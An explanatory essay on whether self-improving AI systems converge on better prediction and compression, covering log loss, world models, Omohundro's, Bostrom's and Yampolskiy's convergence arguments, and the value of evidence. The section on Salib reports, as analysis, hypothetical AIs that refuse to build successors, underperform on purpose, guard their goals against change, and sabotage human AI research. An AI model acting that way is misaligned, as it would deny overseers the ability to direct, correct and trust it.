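# Do self-improving AI systems converge on better prediction and compression?

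## The claim and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-improvement is a process in which a system changes its own code, weights or design, or builds its successor, and keeps the changes that pass some test. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors, but practical work has grown quickly only recently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on systems that take some part in improving themselves. In the portion used to measure growth, the number of papers rose from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

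Some writers expect self-improving systems, whatever goals they start with, to drift toward designs that predict their observations better and so compress them into fewer bits. They argue that a better model of the world helps with almost any goal.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

A system can only improve relative to some standard of "better". Chen and colleagues define a self-improving system as one that helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where an evaluator determines what counts as better. The evaluator may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a learned model of human ratings, or a person. A process's acceptance test is the rule for deciding whether to keep a change. Processes differ a good deal in who or what applies this test and in what it measures.

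In the purest case, an agent rewrites itself by its own judgement. The standard example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine as searching for changes to its own code and adopting one only when it can prove that the change will raise its expected total future reward. The proof must account for every later rewrite that might follow. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the component that searches for proofs. The test for accepting a change is therefore part of the agent and is based on the agent's own goal.

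Other systems improve because an outer process generates variants and selects among them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a recent example. The agent being improved is a program. A second agent reads the program's earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. The grades come from a fixed set of tasks in three families of AI research and development. Each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the second agent edits next. The program may change how it chooses among its own trial solutions, but the rule that decides which programs survive stays fixed and uses a different score from the one the program works with. If the program has goals of its own, they affect its survival only through the grade.

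Not everyone would call this recursive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reserves the term for systems in which a retained change alters how the next improvement is made, and counts systems with largely fixed outer rules only as precursors. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish bounded refinement against a fixed external evaluator from open-ended improvement, which also rewrites the evaluation criteria. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded.

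Finally, AI systems can help people build the next system. This kind of recursion doesn't require a program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. People still chose most of the goals, and Anthropic said that no system could yet design and develop its own successor autonomously. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) prefer the term "co-improvement" when humans remain partners in the process, and reserve "self-improvement" for processes without them. The broader usage of "self-improvement" includes both, because AI helps make its successor in both cases. The acceptance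 test is then whatever persuades the developers to merge code or to train or release a model.

It is hard to establish how much this last kind of improvement already matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risk, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that share, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement. Critics mentioned in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* attribute the gains to fast-growing spending on computing power, but METR considered and rejected that explanation.

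### Prediction and compression as one task

A prediction here assigns a probability to each thing that might happen next. A single best guess does not qualify, because it leaves out how confident the predictor was. Predictions are usually scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, and 0 bits if it was 1. If an outcome given probability 0 happens, the loss is infinite. Losses add up over a sequence, and a lower total means a better predictor.

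Compression means encoding data in fewer bits without losing information. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, and the length of the compressed data almost exactly equals the predictor's total log loss on that data.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the tosses of a coin that both sender and receiver know lands heads 60% of the time. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives the lower 60% to heads and the upper 40% to tails. If the first toss is heads, the sender keeps the interval from 0 to 0.6 and divides it in the same proportions. A second head leaves 0 to 0.36. A tail on the third toss leaves the upper 40% of that, from 0.216 to 0.36. The width of the remaining interval is always the probability of the whole sequence, here 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The sender then transmits a binary fraction that identifies the final interval, and the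 receiver repeats the divisions to recover the tosses. Each binary digit halves the range of possibilities, so an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ digits, and $-\log_2 w$ is the predictor's total log loss.

If heads has probability 0.6, a particular sequence of ten tosses with six heads has probability $0.6^6 \times 0.4^4$, or about 0.00119, which corresponds to 9.71 bits. Writing a 1 for each head and a 0 for each tail takes 10 bits. Rounding adds about one bit to the whole message, so the saving only shows over long sequences, where it is about 29 bits per thousand tosses.

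Now suppose the predictor is wrong about the coin. The table gives the code length for the tosses under various beliefs about the chance of heads, while the true chance stays at 60%.

| Believed chance of heads | Bits for a head | Bits for a tail | Average bits per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no model) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% (true) | 0.737 | 1.322 | 0.971 |
| 70% | 0.515 | 1.737 | 1.004 |
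| 90% | 0.152 | 3.322 | 1.420 |

A belief of 70% gets the direction of the bias right but still does worse than no model at all. It uses fewer bits for heads and more for tails, and tails come up often enough that the average is higher. The mistake adds about 0.033 bits a toss, the difference between 1.004 and 0.971. Information theorists call this difference the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when the believed probabilities match the true ones.

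Nothing in this depends on coins. The average code length under the true odds is the entropy of the source, and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can beat it on average. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) states the consequence for learned models: the closer a model's distribution comes to that of the data, the shorter the expected code, down to the entropy. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and arithmetic coding turns its forecasts for a text of $n$ tokens into a file of roughly

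$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q_1} + \log_2 \frac{1}{q_2} + \dots + \log_2 \frac{1}{q_n}$$

bits, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). Here $q_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token in view of the tokens before it, so the sum is the model's total log loss on the text.

An ordinary compressor such as gzip can also be turned into a predictor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that appends each possible next symbol in turn to the data so far and measures how many bits it adds to the compressed file. A symbol that adds 3 bits gets a probability weight of one eighth, and one that adds 1 bit gets one half.

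The experiments of Delétang and colleagues also show two ambiguities in the phrase "better at compression". The first is which data the system compresses. They trained small neural networks on Wikipedia text and then used them to compress text, patches of photographs and recorded speech. A network with 200,000 parameters (its adjustable numbers) shrank the text to 30.9% of its original size, and one with 3.2 million parameters shrank it to 17.0%. Both networks made the photographs and speech larger, and the network that was better on text was worse on both. It expanded photographs to 215.8% of their original size, against 194.0% for the smaller network, and speech to 228.2%, against 146.6%. Chinchilla, a far larger model trained mainly on text, shrank photographs to 43.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. Skill at compressing one kind of data therefore carries over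 to other kinds only sometimes, so a claim that a system is a better predictor needs to specify the data.

The other ambiguity is whether to count the size of the model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but if the receiver has no copy of the model, the sender has to transmit that too, and the total comes to 1,408.9%. Log loss equals the code length of the data alone, assuming the sender and receiver both already have the model. Someone who says that a system has become a better compressor may mean that the encoded data has become shorter, or that the data and model together have, and a change can easily achieve one without the other.

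### World models

Forecasting a coin involves no action, but an agent with a goal also needs to predict what each possible action would lead to. A world model is information in a system that can be used to predict how its environment will change, including in response to the system's actions. In the simplest notation, it gives $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each possible next state of the environment given the current state and the action taken. Log loss scores these predictions as it does forecasts of the coin, using the probability the model assigned to the state that followed the action.

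Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, contrasts a world model with a policy, which maps an agent's history and task to its next action. In chess, a world model predicts the positions that each move and reply could lead to, and a policy picks the move. Zhu also notes that researchers apply "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that a policy can be seen as containing a world model implicitly, because choosing well may require it to track how the environment behaves. On the broad definition, a system has a world model if someone who examined it could extract predictions of how its environment behaves, even if none of its components is called one.

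A world model can leave out much of the world. For example, a model of the atmosphere built for weather forecasting omits nearly everything about the ground beneath it. Two systems can therefore both have good world models that barely overlap.

### Means and ends

Philosophers distinguish what is valuable for its own sake from what is valuable because of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* notes that the first kind, usually called intrinsic value, has traditionally been central to ethics. "Final value" is the more exact term when the contrast is with instrumental value, which is value as a means.

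Very different goals can call for the same means. A ferry captain, a smuggler and a marine biologist want different things, but all of them want an accurate tide table. The table has instrumental value for them, meaning that it helps them achieve their goals even if they don't care about tide tables for their own sake. Someone who knew only that their goals involved a stretch of coast could have guessed that they would want one. Stephen Omohundro applied this idea to self-improving AI. According to the convergence claim, an accurate world model is useful in the same way for nearly every goal.

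Something has instrumental value only while it serves an end. A smuggler who values a tide table only for his work has no use for it once he moves inland, however accurate it is. Someone who found tides fascinating for their own sake would still keep it.

### What would count as convergence

The term "convergence" is used for two different claims. The weak convergence claim is that self-improving systems with different goals tend to acquire more accurate world models, so that later versions of a system predict better than earlier ones on some range of observations. The strong convergence claim is that self-improving systems with different origins end up with the same, or nearly the same, architecture. Yampolskiy (2015) put forward the strong claim in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. The common design he had in mind builds on universal induction,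 Ray Solomonoff's method of weighing every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity.

Evidence that two systems predict equally well is not automatically evidence that they share a design, or the reverse. Log loss depends only on the probabilities a predictor gives. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a program that stores the number 0.6 and a program that calculates it from the coin's shape and weight will both code the tosses at an average of 0.971 bits each. Systems with the same design can also differ in accuracy. For example, two networks with identical layouts, one trained on text and the other on photographs, can hold very different information about the world.

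It also matters whether prediction is the target of a self-improvement process or a by-product. Prediction is the target when the acceptance test measures it, as in the initial training of language models, which adjusts the weights to lower the log loss. Delétang and colleagues accordingly describe this as training for maximum compression. Prediction is a by-product when the test measures something else, such as the share of programming tasks solved. Forecasts then improve only if better forecasts help the system pass the test. Weston and Foerster similarly say that general improvements to a model improve some research skills as a by-product, but that skills typically improve further when developers target them.

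This distinction concerns the test, whereas the one between final and instrumental value concerns the system's goals, so a system's target and its goal can differ. A language model that training has selected for low log loss need not value prediction, or anything else. A Gödel machine whose reward was the accuracy of its forecasts would have prediction as both its goal and its target. If developers keep every change that lowers the log loss, a fall in log loss is the result they selected for, and it would happen whether or not prediction is useful for other goals. The weak claim therefore adds something only about processes that select for something other than prediction.

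## The argument for convergence and who has made it

The argument came into AI research from economics. In September 2007 Stephen Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving software, gave a talk about how such software would behave. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he argues that its behavior can be predicted, even though someone who understands today's version may not understand the version it writes next. He argues that neural networks, theorem provers and evolutionary programs would all end up in the same small class of designs if they kept improving themselves, because each would get rid of its own irrationalities.

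### Removing irrationality

Pursuing any goal, computational or physical, takes space, time, matter and usable energy. Omohundro calls a flaw a vulnerability if it uses up these resources without producing anything the system values. His simplest example is a person who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Each trip takes this person somewhere they prefer, but after three trips they are back in Palo Alto with less fuel.

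Inconsistent beliefs can be exploited too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains.

According to a theorem that Omohundro adapted from the founders of decision theory, a system with none of these vulnerabilities must behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks. Such an agent has a utility function $U$, which gives a number for how desirable each outcome is, and a probability distribution $P$, which represents its beliefs. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

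$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The sum runs over the possible outcomes $o$. Prediction enters only through $P$, and the theorem constrains $P$ very little. The person with the rain tickets can avoid a guaranteed loss to the bookmaker by moving to 60% and 40%, but 95% and 5% would work just as well even if the true chance of rain is 50%, so consistent beliefs can be badly wrong. In Omohundro's account, accuracy comes from learning, as the agent updates its model after each action according to what happened.

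Omohundro's systems therefore converge on a way of making decisions. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) calls this an architecture in its abstract and traces it to John von Neumann's work on microeconomics, but "architecture" has a looser meaning here than in the strong convergence claim. Two agents can share this architecture and still run different code, pursue different goals and, if their experience differs, hold different beliefs.

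Omohundro thought that self-improvement would remove irrationality more thoroughly than evolution does. He recalled a male bird that took its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution would have removed that habit only if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers. He argued that a self-improving system would look for flaws that might appear in situations it had never met and fix them in advance. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. The argument fits an agent that inspects and rewrites itself better than it fits an outer program that generates variants and grades them on a fixed set of tasks. Like evolution, such a program removes only the flaws that its tests expose.

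The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that even an agent with foresight is under strong pressure to make its beliefs consistent. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. It is hard to avoid betting entirely, because even choosing between two motorways is a kind of bet on the traffic. But the agent is only guaranteed to lose if somebody arranges the right series of choices, and in most environments nobody has a reason to do that.

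### Dividing resources among the parts

The argument for compression starts from efficiency. A system with limited memory and computing time has to divide them among its parts, and Omohundro proposed a rule for this, the Resource Balance Principle. His example is the human body, where the heart and lungs compete for space in the chest. A bigger heart pumps blood better, and bigger lungs take in more air. If a little more space would help the body more in the heart than in the lungs, the heart should grow and the lungs should shrink. The space is best divided when a little more of it would help the body equally in either organ.

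In symbols, let $r_i$ be the amount of a resource that part $i$ receives, and let expected utility be a function $V(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ of the whole division. At the best division

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial r_1} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial r_2} = \dots = \frac{\partial V}{\partial r_n}$$

for all the parts that receive anything.

Consider a made-up system that has 100 units of memory to divide between a forecaster and a planner. With $f$ units the forecaster adds $10\sqrt{f}$ to expected utility, and with $m$ units the planner adds $20\sqrt{m}$. An extra unit is worth $5/\sqrt{f}$ to the forecaster and $10/\sqrt{m}$ to the planner. Total utility is highest when these are equal, which happens when $m = 4f$, so the forecaster should get 20 units and the planner 80, for a total of 223.6. An even split yields 212.1. A system that began with an even split would therefore improve itself by moving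 30 units from its forecaster to its planner, and its forecasts would get worse. If the system later acquired another 100 units, the best amount for the forecaster would rise from 20 units to 40. This rule for dividing memory gives some support to the idea that prediction improves as a system's resources grow, but it doesn't imply that each improvement along the way makes prediction better.

Omohundro applied the same rule to memories. In his account, a rational system keeps memories only to improve its later decisions. It should store what it learned from meeting a tiger in full, because that memory could one day prevent its death. It might compress a less important memory, merge a still less important one with others into a compressed model, and forget the least useful altogether. Only some of this is compression in the strict sense, since merging and forgetting both lose information. The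 rule also differs from log loss, which weights each kind of event by how often it happens. Tiger encounters are rare, so they would have little effect on log loss, but Omohundro's rule also takes into account what is at stake.

His other example uses lossless compression. A computer has a large main memory and a small, fast one called a cache, and moving data between them takes time. A self-improving system might save time by keeping its data compressed in main memory and unpacking them in the cache. Predicting those data better would let the system compress them further. But the data are the system's own files, and skill at compressing those need not carry over to observations of the world, so the efficiency argument alone doesn't show that the system would develop a better model of the world.

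### Knowledge as a common means

Bostrom's argument that agents will seek better prediction is shorter and assumes less. In his instrumental convergence thesis, he argues that some things make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of his examples is cognitive enhancement. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. An agent that improves these skills makes better decisions, which makes it more likely to achieve its goals. For similar reasons, it will tend to value many kinds of information.

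*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) called such tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word misleads because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom also suggests several ways the reason to acquire knowledge might be outweighed. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may have little use for knowledge of its own. Acquiring, storing and processing knowledge takes time and resources. Some agents might have goals that involve staying ignorant of certain facts, or might gain from ignorance in dealings with others. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

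Bostrom describes one case in which an agent would put enormous value on improving its own mind. This agent has fairly unlimited goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and it would value the improvement so highly because it could gain great influence over the future. In other cases, his argument supports a tendency with many exceptions. It doesn't support the strong claim, because two agents can both have reason to become better predictors without having reason to do it in the same way.

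### A single end point

The strong claim comes from Yampolskiy, who offers his "RSI Convergence Theory" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) as an intuition from a thought experiment. He supposes that there is a highest possible level of intelligence, which systems that start from different designs will reach by different routes. Once there, they can improve only by getting faster, and he expects them to do so by shrinking their source code. Each would eventually find the smallest program with that level of ability, and if there is only one such program, they would all be running it. He expects this program to resemble a computable version of AIXI, a theoretical superintelligent agent that is itself impossible to compute.

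He means sameness literally. He speculates that converged systems at opposite ends of the universe could cooperate without ever being in contact, because each would know the other was the same agent and could simulate it perfectly.

Yampolskiy acknowledges three exceptions. The systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit. They will also fail to converge if several equally short programs reach the limit, or if the systems are not general intelligences and are optimised for different environments. The last exception is broad, since developers train and grade existing systems on particular kinds of data and tasks.

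The inference from speed to short code is also doubtful. A program that stores the answers it needs most often is longer than one that recomputes them each time, but it is usually faster. A system optimizing for speed might therefore lengthen its code. Two systems given different questions would store different answers, so they could become less alike even if they were equally capable.

Convergence can mean that one system stops improving or that different systems end up alike, and another example in the same paper shows how easily one can confuse the two. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and then processes its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing would change. This program has converged in the first sense. A program that began with different methods would also stop improving,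 but it could end up different from the first program.

### Learning under selection

Omohundro and Bostrom reason about an agent that has a goal and can tell what would help achieve it. *Convergence Towards World-Models*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, does not assume such an agent. It starts from selection pressure, meaning feedback that gradually adjusts a system, such as the training of a neural network, natural selection among animals or the effect of a market on a company. At first the system has no information about its surroundings or what the feedback depends on, so any regularity might matter. The post concludes that selection will push the system toward learning as many regularities as possible, so that it can search them for the source of the feedback.

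A simple mathematical model supports this. The environment is a network of variables, and the next value of each variable depends on the current values of some others. The system can observe some variables and set others, and its score depends on variables that may be far from both. If the score depends directly on a variable the system sets, the system only has to find the right setting and needs no model of the environment. If the action affects the score through a chain of other variables, the best action also depends on everything else that feeds into the chain. Suppose every variable depends on three others and no two lines of influence overlap. The best action then depends on 2 other current values if it is one step from the target, 8 if it is two steps away, 26 if it is three steps away, and $3^n - 1$ if it is $n$ steps away.

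Simple rules that link an observation to a response, such as "if the light is on, press the lever", soon become inadequate in such an environment. A system with a model can infer the state of variables it doesn't observe and predict how its actions will affect distant ones, so it can use many more rules. This is the most important part of the post because it explains why a wider range of harder tasks might call for a model even if nobody was trying to produce one.

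The post's conclusion goes further than the model supports. The post acknowledges that influences can cancel out, in which case a coarse summary of the environment would be enough. It also assumes that some mechanism identifies which rules contributed to a good score. The step from "any regularity might matter" to "learn all of them" ignores the resources that learning takes, although the feedback that shows which regularities matter also shows, over time, which ones can be ignored.

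The post itself describes a further difficulty. Before the system has modeled the variables that determine the score, it may find a rule that controls something closely correlated with them. If that rule already earns most of the available score, a better rule adds little and may never replace it. The post presents this as a reason to expect systems with the wrong goals. It is equally a reason to expect incomplete world models, since a system that scores nearly full marks by controlling a correlated variable gets very little feedback that would push it to learn more.

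### Five premises

These arguments overlap, but none of their authors lays out all the steps. Stated in full, the argument for convergence needs five premises:

1. The system keeps changes that raise its score, where the score is whatever its acceptance test measures.
2. Better forecasts raise the score for most goals.
3. Broad competence requires an accurate world model.
4. Accuracy has one direction, and an ideal end that all systems share.
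5. The gain from better forecasts exceeds the cost of computing them, and no cheaper way to raise the score exists.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 is only that better forecasts help. A chess program that predicted its opponent's replies more accurately would win more games, but it might win just as many by memorising openings or searching more positions instead. Premise 3 is that nothing can substitute for better forecasts when the range of tasks is wide enough. If that is true, a system that becomes broadly competent must have acquired an accurate world model, even if nobody was aiming for one.

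The authors rely on these premises to very different degrees.

| Premise | Omohundro | Bostrom | Yampolskiy | *Convergence Towards World-Models* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keeps what raises the score | Yes, by the agent's own choice | Yes, where the agent sees the reason | Yes | Yes, through outside feedback |
| 2. Forecasts help most goals | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Taken for granted | Yes |
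| 3. Competence requires a model | Not needed | Not needed | Implied by the AIXI-like end point | Argued for directly |
| 4. One direction and a shared end | Shared ideal of rational choice | Not needed | Central | Complete model as the limit |
| 5. Worth the cost, nothing cheaper | Weighs costs part by part | Says it can fail | Taken for granted | Assumed, though stand-in targets tell against it |

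The weak convergence claim depends on premises 1 and 5, together with either 2 or 3. It can hold despite exceptions to all of them, because it describes a tendency. Premise 3 would also partly replace premise 5. If broad competence requires a world model, then there is no easier way to achieve broad competence, although there might still be an easier way to get a high score.

The strong claim also needs premise 4, and even all five premises together don't establish it. They would bring all systems toward the same predictions, but systems with different designs can make the same predictions. Among these arguments, only Yampolskiy's appeal to a shortest program might show that the designs converge too, and it depends on his doubtful inference from speed to short code.

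### Keeping what raises the score

Premise 1 can be false even though a self-improvement process is, by definition, one that keeps the changes that pass its test. A change may pass the test without making the system better, and an agent that could improve itself may decide not to.

The Gödel machine deals with the first problem by demanding proof. In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) the initial program contains some method for acting in the world, a component that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware and software, what it knows about its environment, the cost of its computations and its utility function. The proof searcher works through pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof, until it has proved a statement of the form

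$$E[U \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[U \mid \text{leave the program as it is}]$$

where $E[U]$ is expected utility. The machine then carries out the rewrite. The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search, and so of any better rewrite that the unchanged program would find later. For this reason the machine will pass over a small gain now if it would prevent a larger one. Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the way the machine initially searches for proofs.

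This test depends only on utility, and Schmidhuber allows any utility function in the axioms. The machine could adopt a rewrite that improves its forecasts, or one that deletes its forecaster to free up computing time, provided it can prove that the rewrite increases utility on balance. The machine also isn't built to favour general methods. Schmidhuber contrasts it with an earlier design called Hsearch, which looks for programs that provably solve a problem for every possible input. If only one input matters, such as a single large number to factorise, a Gödel machine doesn't spend time on the rest. Premise 1 holds as firmly for this machine as it could for any system, but it implies nothing about prediction without premise 2 or 3.

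Proof is also a demanding standard. Yampolskiy lists Löb's theorem among the obstacles to self-improvement. The theorem implies that a reasonably powerful, consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that accepts changes only on proof will therefore have trouble proving that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable, and it may have to reject changes that would have helped.

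Practical systems use measurement instead, so they accept more changes, including some that are not improvements. Yampolskiy doubts that any change to a general-purpose system is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area usually comes with a loss in another. If one version plays better chess and the other better poker, someone has to decide how much each game counts before calling either version better. He also worries that bugs too minor to affect performance would escape testing and could build up over many generations until the system makes serious errors. When a system selects changes by measurement, premise 1 still holds for the score, but whether it holds for anything else depends on how well the score was chosen.

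The second problem is that a capable AI might not want to improve itself, as the law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024). People who worry about advanced AI argue that a system more capable than its makers, with goals that differ from theirs, would endanger them. Salib argues that the same reasoning applies when the maker is an AI.

Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and in training it comes to value bending metal into paper clips. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the reward's standard, but it is a rival to the first AI because it will use up metal the first AI wanted to bend. Giving the successor an exact copy of the reward doesn't solve the problem, because a system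 can come to value something other than what its training rewards.

Salib cites an experiment in which this happened. Researchers trained an AI in a virtual environment where it earned rewards by opening chests. Each chest took a key, and there were always more chests than keys. They then moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

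Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor, which means making sure that the successor shares its goals. He expects AIs to gain them in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can understand the danger, very few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If so, an AI of roughly human ability would see the danger and stop until it had solved alignment. Salib adds that a few such AIs could probably coordinate better than competing companies do, and might even sabotage human research to stop people from building more capable systems.

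The best reply to Salib is that most self-improvement doesn't depend on what the system wants. He concedes much of this. His argument covers only systems that pursue improvement as a means to their own goals, not narrow tools that people might use to improve AI. He also accepts that people may keep building more capable systems, and predicts a plateau only if the AIs have some control over whether that happens. At present they have little, because in most processes an outer program or a company decides which changes to keep. A reluctant system would slow such a process only by refusing to do the work or doing it badly on purpose.

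Salib's objection is stronger against an agent that rewrites itself by its own judgement, but even then it does not refute premise 1. An agent that refuses to create a successor with different goals is applying its own test, and it rejects the successor because that successor would probably serve the agent's present goals less well. Bostrom likewise expects most agents to have a reason to protect their final goals from change. If Salib is right, fewer changes pass the test than the usual argument assumes, and those that do will mostly leave the agent's goals alone.

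An agent that is wary of changing its own goals could well still accept improvements to prediction. In Omohundro's rational agent, beliefs and utilities are separate, so the agent could improve its beliefs without changing its utilities. Current neural networks have no such division, and Salib describes their goals as scattered across billions of parameters, so retraining a network to forecast better might also change its goals. But an agent can add better sensors, a larger store of records or a separate forecasting program without retraining. An agent as cautious as the one Salib describes would improve itself more slowly than the usual argument implies, and it would have some reason to start with its world model.

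## What a more accurate forecast is worth to an agent with a goal

The best formal support for premise 2, that better forecasts raise the score for most goals, is a 1967 note by I. J. Good on the value of evidence. It proves that an agent which maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts.

### Free evidence

Suppose a fruit farmer can pay 1 to cover her trees on a cold night, and frost on uncovered trees destroys fruit worth 4. She puts the chance of frost at 20%, so she leaves the trees bare, because her expected loss is 0.8 if she does and 1 if she covers them.

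Now suppose she can read a free weather report before deciding. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the report will raise her estimate to 60%, and that otherwise it will lower it to 10%. She would cover the trees at 60%, losing 1, and leave them bare at 10%, expecting to lose 0.4. Before opening the report, she therefore expects to lose 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 instead of 0.8, so the report is worth 0.28 to her.

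The general proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs step by step, compares two ways of choosing. An agent that acts without looking has to pick one act $A_j$ for every possible result $e_k$. An agent that looks can pick a different act for each result. Their expected utilities are the left and right sides of

$$\max_j \sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(A_j \mid e_k) \;\le\; \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j \mid e_k)$$

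The right side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the result can still ignore it and act as it would have otherwise. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result. A report that could only move the farmer's estimate to 15% or 24% would be worth nothing to her, since she would leave the trees bare in either case.

The probabilities in this formula are the agent's own, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs also expects to gain from evidence, and may be wrong. According to Torsell, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson showed in 1931 that a bettor whose probabilities match the real frequencies will actually win at least as much with more evidence. If the probabilities might not match, only the bettor's expected winnings are guaranteed not to fall. Good's theorem is also about expected gains, so it supports the claim that an agent would want better forecasts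 more strongly than the claim that the agent will profit from them.

Self-improvement often changes how a system processes evidence rather than how much evidence it has. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms shows that a more general version of the theorem covers this case. The agent need not know what it will observe, or even whether it will observe anything rather than just think harder about what it already knows. It only has to regard the coming change in its beliefs as learning. For example, if it supposes that it will end up giving rain a probability of 70%, its current probability of rain, given that supposition, must also be 70%. An agent that trusts a new forecaster in this way expects to do at least as well with it as without it.

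Consulting a forecaster requires less trust than replacing one's own judgement with its forecasts. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines an adviser who is always certain of the wrong answer. Someone who adopted his beliefs would always be wrong, but someone who knew his record could reverse his opinions and always be right. A system that adds a forecaster and learns how to interpret its forecasts therefore takes less risk than one that overwrites its old forecaster.

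### When knowing more does harm

The evidence has to be free, and collecting it must not change what is being tested. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, which ruins it. The agent must also expect to use the evidence sensibly. A prisoner who believes that his captor is about to make him draw the opposite conclusion from whatever he sees has good reason not to look.

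Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more, unless she first learned who the villain was. Cases like this, where the knowledge itself makes the outcome worse, are probably rare among the goals people discuss for AI systems, which mostly concern the state of the world outside the system.

Rivals are a more serious problem, because they can react to what an agent knows. Two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. If one of them can see that the other has already driven onto it, she has to wait. The other driver knows she can see, so he has good reason to go first. If she couldn't see, he would have to worry that she might drive on too. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) write in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that seeing the first mover's move generally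 hurts the second mover in games where moving first is an advantage.

Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, found games in which information helps both players, helps only the player who gets it, helps only the player who doesn't, or hurts both. The only games they exempt, with conditions, are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe games in which the player with better information about the economy earns less than a poorly informed rival, because the better-informed player may be less sure what the rival will do.

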